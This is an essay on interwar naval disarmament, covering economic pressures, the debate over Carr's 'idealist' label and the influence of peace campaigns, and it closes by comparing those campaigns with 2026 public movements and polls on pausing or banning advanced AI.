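Older histories say that the Treasury used the Ten-Year Rule to starve the armed services of money. John Ferris, a historian of British strategy in the 1920s, showed that this was exaggerated, because the Treasury could not cut the services' estimates as it pleased. He also argued that Britain was not disarming in the early 1920s but building its largest peacetime navy, which Fanning finds persuasive. Bell (2010), in *Winston Churchill and the Ten-Year Rule*, also finds that the rule had very little effect.

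A dispute over cruisers in 1925 supports the view that the need to save money limited navies. Churchill argued that the government could not pay for both the Admiralty's cruisers and its own welfare reforms, and he saw no threat in the Far East that required more ships. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin guessed that Churchill would accept defeat but that the navy minister, William Bridgeman, would resign. Baldwin sided with the Admiralty, which agreed to postpone some submarines and destroyers.

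The Ten Year Rule still matters to the argument about money and ideas because it was a forecast. Ministers felt able to save money because they expected no great war, which was reasonable in 1919 with Germany disarmed. This expectation was not pacifism, since a minister could hold it and also think that Britain would need a large fleet as soon as an enemy appeared.

### Why America built less than the treaties allowed

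The best evidence that thrift limited navies comes from Congress, which for years declined to pay for ships that no treaty prohibited. In 1922 a House subcommittee under Patrick Kelley of Michigan cut $100 million from the navy's budget. It also wanted to reduce the navy from 100,000 men to 65,000, fewer than Japan had. Kelley argued that the navy would still get twice as much money as before the war. The Harding administration fought off the deepest personnel cuts, but the navy complained that it could hardly maintain its ships. Four battleships broke down during manoeuvres in the spring of 1924.

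In December 1924 Congress authorised eight cruisers but provided no money to build them. By 1926 it had funded five. President Coolidge opposed funding the other three, and in January 1927 the House refused by two votes to fund them. The Senate then voted two to one in favour, the House gave way, and in March Coolidge reluctantly signed a bill that included $450,000 to begin work on them.

American naval spending fell from about $650 million in fiscal 1921 to about $330 million in 1923, and it stayed between roughly $310 million and $375 million for the next ten years. The Washington treaty caused only part of the fall, since the navy was also still shrinking from its wartime size.

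Thrift was only one of the motives for limiting navies. Coolidge was famously careful with money, but he also believed, as many of his generation did, that the arms race before 1914 had caused the world war. Nobody can tell whether either reason alone would have been enough to make him oppose a cruiser. Congress was also hearing from both peace groups and taxpayers.

### Taxpayers and peace groups on the same side

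Before the First World War, American politicians were already combining moral and financial arguments for limiting the navy. Svonavec's *The "Little Navy" Faction in the House of Representatives* describes a 1913 resolution by Walter Hensley, a Missouri Democrat, to stop building capital ships for a year. Hensley said the government could spend the money on something else or leave it with the taxpayers. Richard Bartholdt, another Missouri congressman, stressed the moral effect on other countries. The House passed the resolution, but the Senate never considered it.

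After the war, peace groups often measured disarmament in money. The League of Nations Union proposed that all countries cut their naval budgets, or their manpower, by the same percentage. American church groups told Coolidge that his cruisers were too expensive and a danger to peace. This was sensible campaigning, because a congressman who had no respect for pacifists might still want to spend less. But it makes it harder for historians to separate pacifism from the wish to save money. One British observer remarked that private groups in America naturally liked naval limits, since they could expect financial relief, moral satisfaction or both.

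Pacifism and the wish to save money could still fail to limit the navy if people were frightened enough. In 1916, with Europe at war, Congress approved nearly 200 ships at a cost of over $500 million. William Borah, who five years later led the campaign for the Washington Conference, supported the programme because he feared that a weak navy would invite war. Taxpayers disliked naval spending in 1916 too, and Hensley was still arguing for disarmament. The main difference in 1921 was that the war was over and no enemy seemed close.

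### After the tax cuts of 1926

American businessmen were the first large group to leave the coalition. Most of them had supported disarmament at the time of the Washington Conference because they hoped for lower taxes. In 1926 Andrew Mellon, the treasury secretary, got them a tax cut unrelated to navies. By 1927, Fanning finds, most business groups opposed disarmament, and many of them wanted a navy to protect overseas trade. When Thomas Lamont of J.P. Morgan addressed the Chamber of Commerce's national convention a month before the Geneva naval conference, he did not mention disarmament.

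Not all businessmen felt strongly about this. Small manufacturers paid little attention to the Geneva conference, and exporters thought war with Britain or Japan was too unlikely to worry about. Bankers, who followed foreign affairs more closely, were the most critical of how the administration handled the conference.

This is good evidence that the businessmen had mainly wanted to save money. How their departure affected the navy is less clear. If Congress had been holding back ships mainly to please business, it should have approved more once business changed its mind. Instead, in early 1928 the House naval committee cut the navy's request from 71 ships to 16. Congress still wanted to save money without business asking it to, and peace groups were still writing letters, so either could have been responsible for the cut.

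A year later the peace groups couldn't persuade the Senate to cut the number of cruisers from fifteen to nine. Without business support, they could help shrink an extravagant request but not a moderate one. They lost partly because the failure at Geneva had made many congressmen more willing to build.

### What the Depression did

If lack of money produced disarmament, the disarmers should have had their greatest success in the early 1930s. American output fell by a third. Congress provided money for eleven destroyers, but the Hoover administration announced that it would build only five. Carl Vinson, the chairman of the House naval committee, called the fleet dangerously weak compared with Japan's, but the House rejected his bill to strengthen it. British naval spending fell to about £50 million in 1932–33, the lowest between the wars.

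The Depression mostly delayed new American ships and did not shrink the navy much. Naval spending fell by about 7 per cent between 1930 and 1933, less than prices fell, partly because shipyards were still working on cruisers that Congress had approved in 1929.

The need to save money did not produce a treaty at the World Disarmament Conference. President Hoover offered savings as one reason for his disarmament plan of 1932, and other governments needed them just as badly, but the conference did not adopt the plan. One reason may be that a treaty saves less money when governments cannot afford to build ships anyway. The economic crisis also drew attention away from disarmament. Owen Young, an American businessman who had helped to reorganise European finances in the 1920s, thought that the conference should recess until governments had reached an economic agreement in London.

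In Japan the Depression had almost the opposite effect. In the 1920s Japanese governments could economise on the navy. As finance minister, Hamaguchi Osachi cut fifty million yen from its estimates for 1925, though he did not cut the cruisers. After 1930 foreign trade fell by 40 per cent, and the slump in silk and rice hurt the small farming families from which many soldiers came. Their poverty helped to radicalise the army. Many naval officers saw the Depression in the West, and new American tariffs on Japanese goods, as reasons to stop co-operating with the Western powers. By 1934 the navy had little trouble getting approval for more ships.

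Hard times limited navies only where politicians who wanted to save money controlled the budget. They did in America and Britain, at least for a while. In Japan, where some of these politicians were being murdered, they were losing control of the budget to the armed forces.

### Warships as public works

After his defeat, Vinson argued instead that building ships would create jobs. In 1933 he persuaded the new president, Franklin Roosevelt, to give the navy $238 million from a public works fund. This was about two-thirds of what the navy had spent the year before.

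The Vinson–Trammell Act followed in March 1934 and authorised building the navy up to the limits in the Washington and London treaties. Fanning writes that it also appropriated money to begin the programme, but Roosevelt (1934) said in *Statement Regarding the Signing of the Vinson Navy Bill* that it "appropriates no money" and that future Congresses would decide whether to build the ships. Roosevelt is the better authority on what he had just signed, although he was also trying to reassure the public and said he hoped that the naval conference planned for 1935 would agree to further reductions.

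The Congressional Record (1934) lists a petition against the bill from Caroline Goodyear and other residents of Great Barrington, Massachusetts. Anti-war feeling was strong that spring, when the Senate began investigating arms makers, but it did not stop the bill.

This is the clearest case in which pacifism and economic concerns favoured opposite policies. The economic argument had been the peace groups' most useful one for over a decade, but they had never controlled which policy it supported, and they lost when it favoured building.

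The case is not perfect, because more than Vinson's argument had changed since his first bill failed. Roosevelt had served as assistant secretary of the navy and liked ships much more than Hoover did, and Japan had announced in March 1933 that it was leaving the League of Nations. Roosevelt may have used jobs as a convenient reason to do what he already wanted. The naval treaties still had some effect, since Congress authorised ships only up to their limits. But politicians who wanted more ships could now use those limits as a target.

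British politicians had recognized the value of shipyard jobs ten years earlier. In October 1923 Baldwin announced several new cruisers in a speech at Plymouth, a naval port. He said he hoped they would ease unemployment and named badly hit yards that might build them. His government fell soon afterwards. Ramsay MacDonald's Labour Party supported disarmament much more strongly, but its first government only reduced the number of cruisers from eight to five, and defended the five partly as work for the unemployed. In the 1930s, according to Fanning, concern about shipyard jobs helped to turn the British public and politicians against disarmament.

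The same politician could want both to spend money on warships and to save it. Baldwin promised cruisers to the dockyards in 1923, but in 1925, when he was back in office, he got the Admiralty to postpone part of its programme.

### How historians rank the causes

Fanning ranks the memory of the world war and the desire to save money above the pressure groups. He thinks that saving money counted most in the United States, where Congress had always been stingy with the navy, but he does not say which of the two mattered more overall. The events of 1929 and 1934 support his placing the groups last.

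Budgets explain fairly well how many ships Congress paid for in a given year, but less well why governments went to the trouble of negotiating a treaty when they could simply have built less. They did so partly because each government worried about what the others would build, and partly because people who remembered the war wanted some assurance that there would not be another.

Roger Dingman, who explains the Washington treaties by what political leaders stood to gain at home, would question whether saving money was a separate cause. Harding came out of the conference with a united party and could turn to tax reform. Lloyd George needed savings to pay for social reforms. On this view, leaders saved money on battleships so they could use it for something more popular. This seems right about both men, but it depends on voters preferring tax cuts or social reforms to battleships, and that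 preference still needs explaining.

### Is the willingness to pay an idea?

Someone who thinks beliefs limited navies could argue that the economic evidence is also evidence about beliefs. When politicians said that the country could not afford a fleet, they often meant that people did not want to pay for one. In the United States, willingness to pay for a fleet changed much more between 1916 and the late 1930s than the ability to pay. Congress voted for a huge fleet in 1916. In 1921, Hughes doubted that Congress would pay for a naval race, although the United States was the richest country in the world. In the late 1930s, Roosevelt ordered a fleet far larger than Japan could match, although the American economy was still weak.

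In the 1920s, Japan's Admiral Katō had thought that American wealth made naval competition hopeless. According to Maurer and Maurer, his successors argued that this wealth would matter little if American leaders lacked the political will to use it. That judgment held for a few years but then proved disastrously wrong.

Historians disagree about how easily leaders could have changed what people would pay for. In *Grand Strategy*, the British official history of rearmament, Gibbs describes appeasement as the product of a national attitude and says that Baldwin and Neville Chamberlain "swam with a very strong tide". David French argues that British opinion was "distinctly malleable" by the middle of 1935, and that ministers could have steered it towards stronger defences if they had given more of a lead (quoted in Beiriger 2024, *David French. Deterrence, Coercion, and Appeasement*). The election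 that November supports French's view, since Baldwin asked for the power to repair Britain's defences and won easily. But he didn't ask voters to accept much higher taxes for it, so the result doesn't show whether they would have.

Decisions about spending do depend on ideas, but if every such decision counts as an idea, no evidence could ever count against the ideational explanation. It is more useful to ask which ideas people held. Some voters in 1922 thought that battleships caused wars. Others thought that there was nobody to fight and would rather have had the money. Both groups supported the Washington treaty, so votes in Congress can't be used to tell them apart. By 1934 Japan held Manchuria and American shipyards needed work, which gave the second group two reasons to accept a bigger navy, while the first group kept signing disarmament petitions.

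## Were the disarmers "idealists"?

"Idealist" is a poor description of the campaigners as a group, though some of them did expect too much of public opinion. They had no common doctrine and disagreed about whether to fight an aggressor. The label owes most to *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939) by E. H. Carr, a former British diplomat who had become a professor of international politics. Carr's own word was "utopian".

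### What Carr accused them of

Carr thought that supporters of the League of Nations trusted world opinion far too much. In his account, they believed that public opinion could prevent war by itself if given the chance, and that the League would replace armies and navies with discussion. Peter Wilson (1998), in *The myth of the 'First Great Debate'*, collects these charges from across the book. Carr's targets included the disarmers. Lynch (1994), in *E.H. Carr, International Relations Theory, and the Societal Origins of International Legal Norms*, notes that Carr named the League of Nations Union (LNU) and counted the campaign for the World Disarmament Conference as utopian.

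Carr also accused the disarmers of ignoring power. In his view, they assumed a "harmony of interests", in which what is good for one country is good for all, and so every country has the same interest in peace. He argued that countries that talk this way usually already have what they want. The Washington ratio of 5:5:3 fits his argument well. Americans and Britons could regard it as a contribution to peace, but many Japanese officers thought it kept their navy in third place.

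Finally, Carr thought utopian ideas had weakened the countries that won the First World War. Richard Crossman, a Labour writer, praised this argument in his 1939 review of the book. He said the victors had engaged in "unilateral psychological disarmament", using their power neither to defend the peace settlement nor to change it peacefully.

This is different from blaming the peace movement for appeasement, the policy of making concessions to Hitler and Mussolini to avoid war. Carr supported appeasement, and Crossman criticised him for it. The charge that the peace movement led to appeasement owes more to Winston Churchill. *European Peace Movements and Their Influence on Policy* (Robbins, 1993) describes the "Churchillian" lesson that many people drew after 1945, that Britain could have avoided the war by being willing to fight earlier and that the peace movement had done harm from the highest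 motives. Later critics used both men's arguments against the same campaigners, even though Carr had wanted Britain to accommodate a stronger Germany and Churchill had wanted Britain to stop it.

### The debate that textbook writers made up

The Kelvingrove Review summarises the story that students of international relations traditionally learn, in which realists such as Carr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau confronted the idealists in a "first great debate" and crushed them.

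Peter Wilson argues that no such debate between realists and idealists took place. Carr's critics answered him at length, but he never published a formal reply, and no other realist replied for him. Morgenthau admired Carr's book but complained that Carr had only the vaguest idea of what morality was, a criticism close to the one the supposed idealists were making.

There was also no idealist school for Carr to defeat. He explicitly condemned nine people as utopians, among them Woodrow Wilson, the journalist Norman Angell and Lord Robert Cecil. By implication he also condemned David Lloyd George, Henry Stimson, Churchill and, in one passage, Karl Marx. It is hard to think of a doctrine they all held.

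Wilson (2012), in *Where are we now in the debate about the first great debate?*, reviews other scholars' findings. Lucian Ashworth looked for a debate between realists and idealists in the writing of the period, but instead found arguments about whether capitalism caused war, whether to appease aggressors or resist them collectively, and, in the United States, whether to get involved at all. Brian Schmidt found that American political scientists supported the League but also criticised it, and expected self-interested states to survive. In a 1995 book they edited on British thinkers, David Long and Peter Wilson found a variety of liberal plans for avoiding war, which later realists had lumped together.

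The story of the great debate seems to have grown out of a different argument. In 1951 Morgenthau published a book that helped start a dispute about ideals and national interest in American foreign policy. Survey writers of the 1970s and 1980s moved this dispute back to the 1920s and 1930s and turned it into a contest between two academic schools. Vigneswaran and Quirk trace how this happened in *International relations' first great debate* and call the story a "misleading caricature".

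The revisionists disagree about whether there was an idealist outlook. Andreas Osiander thinks there was, based on the belief that industry was pushing countries towards closer organisation whether they wanted it or not. Peter Wilson answers that this describes Angell but not others, such as the Labour politician Philip Noel-Baker. He accepts that the great debate is not a complete fiction, since people argued about war and order throughout the period. His case against a single idealist school is convincing, but it leaves open whether particular campaigners deserved Carr's criticism.

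### Angell, Cecil, Noel-Baker and Sheppard

Angell had become famous before 1914 by arguing that war was no longer profitable. This comes close to what Carr called the harmony of interests, because it assumes that countries will keep the peace once they understand their own advantage. But Angell was hardly neglecting power in the 1930s, when he wanted Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union to stand together against Hitler and Mussolini. The National Interest's *E.H. Carr* concedes that Angell guessed right about Hitler and Carr guessed wrong, though it adds that one mistake does not refute Carr's general analysis. That is fair, but one mistake does not refute Angell's side either. Leonard Woolf, another supporter of the League, complained that Carr treated the League's collapse as proof that it had been utopian. Carr did not say the same of Neville Chamberlain's appeasement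 policy, which had also collapsed.

The charge of trusting public opinion fits Cecil best. In 1919 he told the House of Commons that the League would rely on public opinion, and that if its founders were wrong about this, they were wrong about everything. Yet that same year he bargained over warships. Fanning describes a temporary understanding between Cecil and Colonel Edward House, Woodrow Wilson's adviser. The Americans would slow their shipbuilding, and the British would let the League Covenant mention the Monroe Doctrine, the American claim to keep European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. By 1934 Cecil was organising the Peace Ballot, which included a question about military measures. He may have underestimated the power of the British Admiralty, which had misled him about cruisers in 1927.

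Noel-Baker had taught international relations and knew a great deal about armaments. He wrote a heavily researched book on private arms manufacturers, so nobody could fairly accuse him of ignoring facts. Peter Wilson criticises him for collecting those facts to support a conclusion he had already reached, that the manufacturers had an interest in war and were helping to bring it about. In a 1943 letter to Cecil, Noel-Baker called Carr "utterly pernicious".

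Dick Sheppard, a Church of England clergyman and strict pacifist, founded the Peace Pledge Union, whose members promised never to support another war. Carr's charge of trusting the League does not fit this kind of pacifism. Robbins describes a small minority of the peace movement who thought the League badly flawed because its plans for sanctions belonged to the old world of the balance of power. A pacifist who thinks killing is wrong also need not believe that world opinion will stop an aggressor. The charge of weakness fits better. A country where everyone had signed Sheppard's pledge could not have threatened Hitler, though ministers knew that most people had not signed it.

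Angell and Cecil were prepared to fight an aggressor, but Sheppard was not. Calling all three men "idealists" hides their disagreement on the most important foreign policy question of the 1930s. In *Liberal Internationalism*, Pugh also finds that the British movement could adapt pragmatically when circumstances changed, as Cecil did.

### Did the peace movement lead to appeasement?

Ashworth thinks the usual account gets this backwards. Supporters of the League objected to the fascist powers from at least 1931, while realists, who respected power, were more willing to come to terms with them. British policy in 1935 partly supports him. Ministers made the naval agreement with Germany without consulting the League, and when they tried to give Italy much of Ethiopia, angry supporters of the League helped stop them.

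The timing also counts against the charge. The disarmament campaign was at its height in 1931 and 1932, and the Peace Ballot ended in 1935. When Chamberlain gave way to Hitler at Munich in 1938, the LNU was losing subscribers. According to Robbins, it is impossible to say what "the peace movement" thought of Munich, because its members were so divided. Some pacifists had learned more about the Nazis and decided that a war against them could be right. By 1939 most people who sympathised with the movement thought the issues were different in kind from those of 1914.

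A narrower version of the charge is harder to dismiss. Peter Wilson holds Angell, Woolf and the scholars Alfred Zimmern and Gilbert Murray partly responsible for "laying the psychological conditions of appeasement" in the 1920s. They wrote of "sanctions", "enforcement" and "common action against aggression" when they meant war. They also failed to explain, while times were good, how many people might die and how much money might be spent on collective security. The organisers of the Peace Ballot did the same when they told voters that a boycott would almost always be enough.

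Robbins adds that governments may have felt less free to act because they assumed the country was against war. But he thinks it too simple to credit or blame the peace movement for this, since ministers had good reasons of their own to avoid war. The campaigners deserve some blame for a public that wanted someone to stop aggressors but did not expect to fight them. But ministers chose to appease Hitler, and many campaigners opposed that decision.

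### Lynch's case for the campaigners

Cecelia Lynch makes the fullest case that the interwar movements achieved something. She first argues that Carr described the movements of the 1920s in terms that suit the 1840s. In the 1840s the British politician Richard Cobden treated free trade and peace as a single cause, because he expected trade to make countries richer and less willing to fight. Carr attacked this idea as the "harmony of interests". But the Crimean War and the American Civil War broke up Cobden's coalition. Suffragists, social reformers and trade unionists later joined the peace movement, and many of them doubted that free markets would bring peace.

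Lynch separates liberal economics (private property and free markets) from liberal politics (equality before the law and representative government). She argues that by the end of the First World War, peace groups no longer agreed about the economics but did agree on applying the political principles to relations between countries.

She calls the results "norms", standards of behaviour that set out rights and obligations. A norm does not necessarily cause a government to do anything, but it gives governments reasons for acting and ways to justify what they do. The campaigners promoted several:

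- All countries should disarm.
- All countries should take part in decisions about peace, and do so as equals.
- Countries should submit their disputes to arbitration.

Before 1914, peace groups concentrated on arbitration. Lynch thinks they came to give disarmament at least as much attention because of submarines, poison gas and aircraft.

Her evidence includes the minutes of the LNU and the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, and cases in which campaigners wanted something their governments did not. The British movement took ten years to persuade its government to sign the Optional Clause, which committed countries to let the World Court judge certain disputes. The British, French and American governments were unenthusiastic about the World Disarmament Conference because they did not want to accept parity in arms. The main evidence in *Beyond Appeasement* (2007), the paperback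 edition of her 1999 book, is the United Nations, whose principles she traces partly to the movements.

Governments resisted the campaigners' principles for ten years, which they would not have done if the principles had suited them well. This is strong evidence against Carr's suggestion that the principles were a cover for British and French interests. The evidence that the campaigners changed policy is weaker. Britain signed the Optional Clause in 1929, soon after Labour had replaced the Conservatives, so the change of government explains the timing at least as well as the campaign does. The governments' reluctance in 1932 shows that the campaigners were independent of them, but the campaigners did not get their convention.

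Lynch mentions that the movements supported naval parity between Britain and the United States. The American navy's General Board wanted parity too, so we can infer little about the campaigners from the acceptance of parity. The principle of equality could also justify building more ships. Germany demanded equal treatment in armaments in 1932, and Japan demanded full naval parity two years later.

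The United Nations fits Lynch's argument about membership better than her argument about equality or disarmament. Nearly every country belongs to it, but five have a veto. Its Charter also provides for less disarmament than Article 8 of the League Covenant did.

### The criticisms that survive

Peter Wilson, who has done as much as anyone to discredit the label "idealist", thinks that many of Carr's criticisms were valid, especially his complaint about a lack of rigour. Angell and Woolf wrote to persuade the public rather than to test a theory. Wilson compares the reformers to shop owners who know that the business needs an overhaul but will not consider a change of ownership. The reformers rarely asked whether people in other parts of the world shared their common sense about peace and security, which was a serious weakness in those who wanted Japan to accept a permanently smaller navy.

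Fanning is also right that few campaigners understood the technical details, though politicians often misunderstood the naval arguments too. Ministers, however, could ask their admirals to explain. A campaigner who could not follow the dispute over six-inch and eight-inch guns could demand an agreement without being able to say which government's offer was fairer.

Even one of Carr's targets agreed that the public had expected too much. Reviewing the book for The Spectator (1939), Zimmern wrote that British voters had cared intensely about foreign affairs but had little experience of them, and that this had led to a long period of "wishful thinking".

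Carr was less right about what the disarmers had overestimated. He attacked the belief that public opinion would support action against aggressors, but the British public did support economic sanctions against Italy in 1935. The greater difficulty was that British opinion had no influence over the governments in Rome and Tokyo, which censored their newspapers.

### Why the label matters

A historian who begins by calling the campaigners idealists may never look for their influence. Carr had concluded that nobody could turn an ideal into an institution. The philosopher Susan Stebbing pointed out in 1941 that this was true by definition, because he used "ideal" to mean something impracticable. By his definition, a plan to scrap dozens of battleships would have been utopian in 1920 but realistic by February 1922, when five governments signed one. A historian who counts every success as realism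 cannot treat any treaty as evidence that ideas mattered.

Woolf also pointed out that Carr called people utopian sometimes because their beliefs were false and sometimes because their policies were impossible. This distinction is useful for judging the disarmers, because a campaigner could wrongly believe that public opinion would prevent all wars and still support a practicable limit on cruisers.

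Rejecting the label "idealist" does not show that the campaigners had any influence, however. Noel-Baker's knowledge of the arms trade did not produce a disarmament convention. Dorothy Detzer knew as well as any lobbyist in Washington how to pressure a congressman, but the Senate still voted for fifteen cruisers.

The review of Davies's book in Connections also criticizes him for staying within the debate between realists and idealists. But a historian can ask whether a campaign changed a government's decision without using either label.

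## What do these campaigns suggest about public pressure to restrain AI?

These campaigns suggest that it is easier for campaigners to persuade governments to discuss limits on AI than to sign a treaty. A treaty would probably depend on whether the American and Chinese governments each saw an advantage in one. But AI differs from battleships in important ways, some of which favour the campaigners.

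Writers who argue about AI agreements often turn to nuclear history. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) does so to argue for AI arms control in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, as does Miotti (2026), the head of the campaign group ControlAI, in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue the opposite in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, using an interwar example, Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles. The naval treaties are a closer comparison, because Japan negotiated and signed its limits, while the victors imposed Versailles on a defeated Germany.

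### What campaigners have asked for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, launched a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in" (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). The signers included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, President Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, and President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also called for binding limits, according to Miotti.

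In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that goes further but has not become law. It would permanently ban superintelligence and halt "advanced" AI development until a new federal regulator sets safety rules, according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site.

Protests over AI are growing but still small. PauseAI (2026), a group that wants an international pause on developing the most advanced AI, counted just over 300 marchers in London on 28 February and called it the largest AI protest yet. A San Francisco rally in September drew about two dozen people (Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reported a nationwide American protest in October that asked Congress for regulation. About 1,000 people came to a PauseAI rally on 21 November, and hundreds joined an Extinction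 Rebellion march in London on 5 December (Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*). By comparison, British disarmers held more than 4,000 demonstrations in the year before the 1932 conference.

### What the polls asked

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but the number who want to stop it depends on the question. An Economist/YouGov survey (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026) and an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026) were about pace alone. Voters had to choose between care and speed in a survey reported in *Fox News Poll* (Balara, 2025). Respondents had four options in a question reported in *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026)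 covers a study of views on superintelligence.

| Date | Question, shortened | Answers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Should anyone develop superintelligence? | 64%: not until scientists agree it is safe and controllable | Hardin |
| December 2025 | Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China? | 8 in 10 careful, 2 in 10 rapid | Balara |
| May 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 71% too fast | Tech Newsday |
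| September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow | Labow |
| September 2026 | What should American AI companies do? (four options) | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| September 2026 | Do you support pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose | Common Dreams |
| October 2026 | Should companies build superintelligent AI? | Over half opposed | Mousicos |

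In September 68 per cent of likely voters in a Data for Progress poll supported the Sanders–Casar proposal, but only 30 per cent of adults in the Quinnipiac poll wanted companies to stop. The results probably differ mainly because Quinnipiac let people choose to slow down instead, while Data for Progress asked only whether they supported or opposed the bill. The Quinnipiac result is a better guide to what people would choose, while the Data for Progress result better indicates how they might react if Congress passed the bill. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

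Campaigners can read too much into such figures, as supporters of the League did with the Peace Ballot. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His institute's poll had found that only 5 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. The other 95 per cent would include anyone who wanted companies to build superintelligence under strict rules.

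A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two-thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. A majority still expected someone to build superhuman AI.

### PauseAI's case for a constituency

da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, make the fullest argument that public pressure would help. They imagine a member of the European Parliament who hears an excellent briefing on the dangers of AI, believes it, and does nothing. Acting would mean a fight with an industry that her government is courting, and none of her voters has written to her about it. A better briefing would not help, but six months of letters might. They say that this is close to what happened in February 2026, when the Belgian MEP Saskia Bricmont agreed with them but asked for more public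 support.

They list five conditions for an international pause:

1. a public mandate that politicians can see
2. agreement among experts and other elites
3. political will in several major powers
4. a technical plan that is ready to use
5. an organisation able to take advantage of a sudden crisis

They think a movement can supply the first, third and fifth.

The interwar record best supports the first and fifth conditions. Telegrams organised by Dorothy Detzer and others probably helped cut the cruiser bill in 1928, and the Peace Ballot's volunteers were already in place when the outcry over the Hoare–Laval plan began in 1935. The third condition is much harder to meet. Interwar campaigns had little success creating political will in more than one major power at a time.

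Governments have also restricted technology without a mass movement. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries restricted human cloning without one, but argue that companies and governments have far stronger reasons to continue with AI. In June 2026 a letter from the American Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models for a time. The department acted on national security grounds, without any marches demanding the withdrawal. According to Dodge and Hochberg, the stated reason was that researchers had got around the models' safeguards.

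Protesters have sometimes stopped other technologies. They helped stop European governments from approving new genetically modified crops for several years from the late 1990s. In 2021 Harvard researchers suspended a balloon test in Sweden, part of a project on reflecting sunlight to cool the Earth, after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected. Both were easier to stop than AI would be. Europe could refuse the crops regardless of what Americans planted, and a university loses much less by cancelling a test than a company does by giving up its main product.

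### A simple demand or a precise one?

da Rui and Fournes argue that a movement needs "one clear, defensible demand" and can't rally behind a list of carefully qualified policies. The Washington Conference supports this. Senator Borah asked for naval talks, Congress voted for them, and Charles Evans Hughes supplied the tonnages later. But in 1932 millions of people signed for disarmament without agreeing on which arms to give up, and governments could praise the cause without conceding anything.

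"Superintelligence" would be difficult to write into a treaty because inspectors can't easily tell in advance whether a system will outperform all humans at most tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting something easier to measure, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, much as the naval treaties limited tonnage. It also proposes banning research that leads towards superintelligence.

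The cruiser race of the 1920s suggests one problem with limiting the computation used to train AI models. After the Washington treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, navies built up to that limit and competed over everything the treaty left out. AI developers could likewise train models right up to the limit and work on getting more out of each computing operation. The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but research is harder for governments to monitor than training runs.

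Broad support can also hide disagreement about what the problem is. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, for *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. A ban on superintelligence might still allow those trucks, and Scher and colleagues' agreement would deliberately preserve access to current, safe AI.

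AI campaigners have an advantage over the interwar ones. Specialists have drafted terms for an AI agreement before any government has called a conference, whereas few interwar peace workers understood the arguments about guns and tonnage. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their plan does not yet exist.

### Who pays for restraint?

Limits on navies saved taxpayers money, which helped the disarmers more than pacifism did, but limits on AI would mostly cost money. Ferguson gives estimates that four large technology companies will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years. A pause would hurt their investors, workers who build data centres, and governments that hope for economic growth. In 1933 and 1934, American politicians came to see warships as a source of jobs, and anti-war feeling did not stop them from ordering more.

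Ferguson offers one financial argument for restraint. The American government has spent more on interest than on defence since 2024, so he thinks it cannot afford an arms race with China. But most of the money for AI comes from companies, and a treaty would save only the government's own spending on military AI.

The nearest equivalents to the taxpayers of 1921 are probably the people who don't want a data centre nearby. In a Quinnipiac poll of March 2026, 65 per cent of Americans opposed one in their community. Their reasons included electricity costs (72 per cent) and water use (64 per cent), according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. Ferguson cites a Data Center Watch count of at least 48 projects, worth $156 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in 2025. No protest about superintelligence has had nearly as tangible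 an effect.

It is unclear how far it restrains AI, because the count combines delays with cancellations, and a company that loses in one county can try another. These allies might also leave if someone else covered the costs, as American businessmen lost interest in disarmament after they got their tax cut in 1926. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to speed up permits for data centres and to make sure they do not raise household electricity bills. If Congress did both, some opponents would have less reason to object, and companies could build faster.

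### The opponents and their money

The lobby against AI regulation is much better funded than the protesters. Ferguson reports that by June 2026 Leading the Future, a political action committee backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had raised more than $125 million in a year. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023. The overall gap between the two sides is smaller, because the Future of Life Institute began a multimillion-dollar campaign for regulation in February.

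Money did not guarantee success for the navy's supporters. The shipbuilders who hired William Shearer gained very little from it, and the hiring led to a Senate investigation. AI companies have had failures too. In December 2025 the group Building America's Future ran advertisements asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Congress did not do so, which Ferguson attributes partly to Bannon's opposition.

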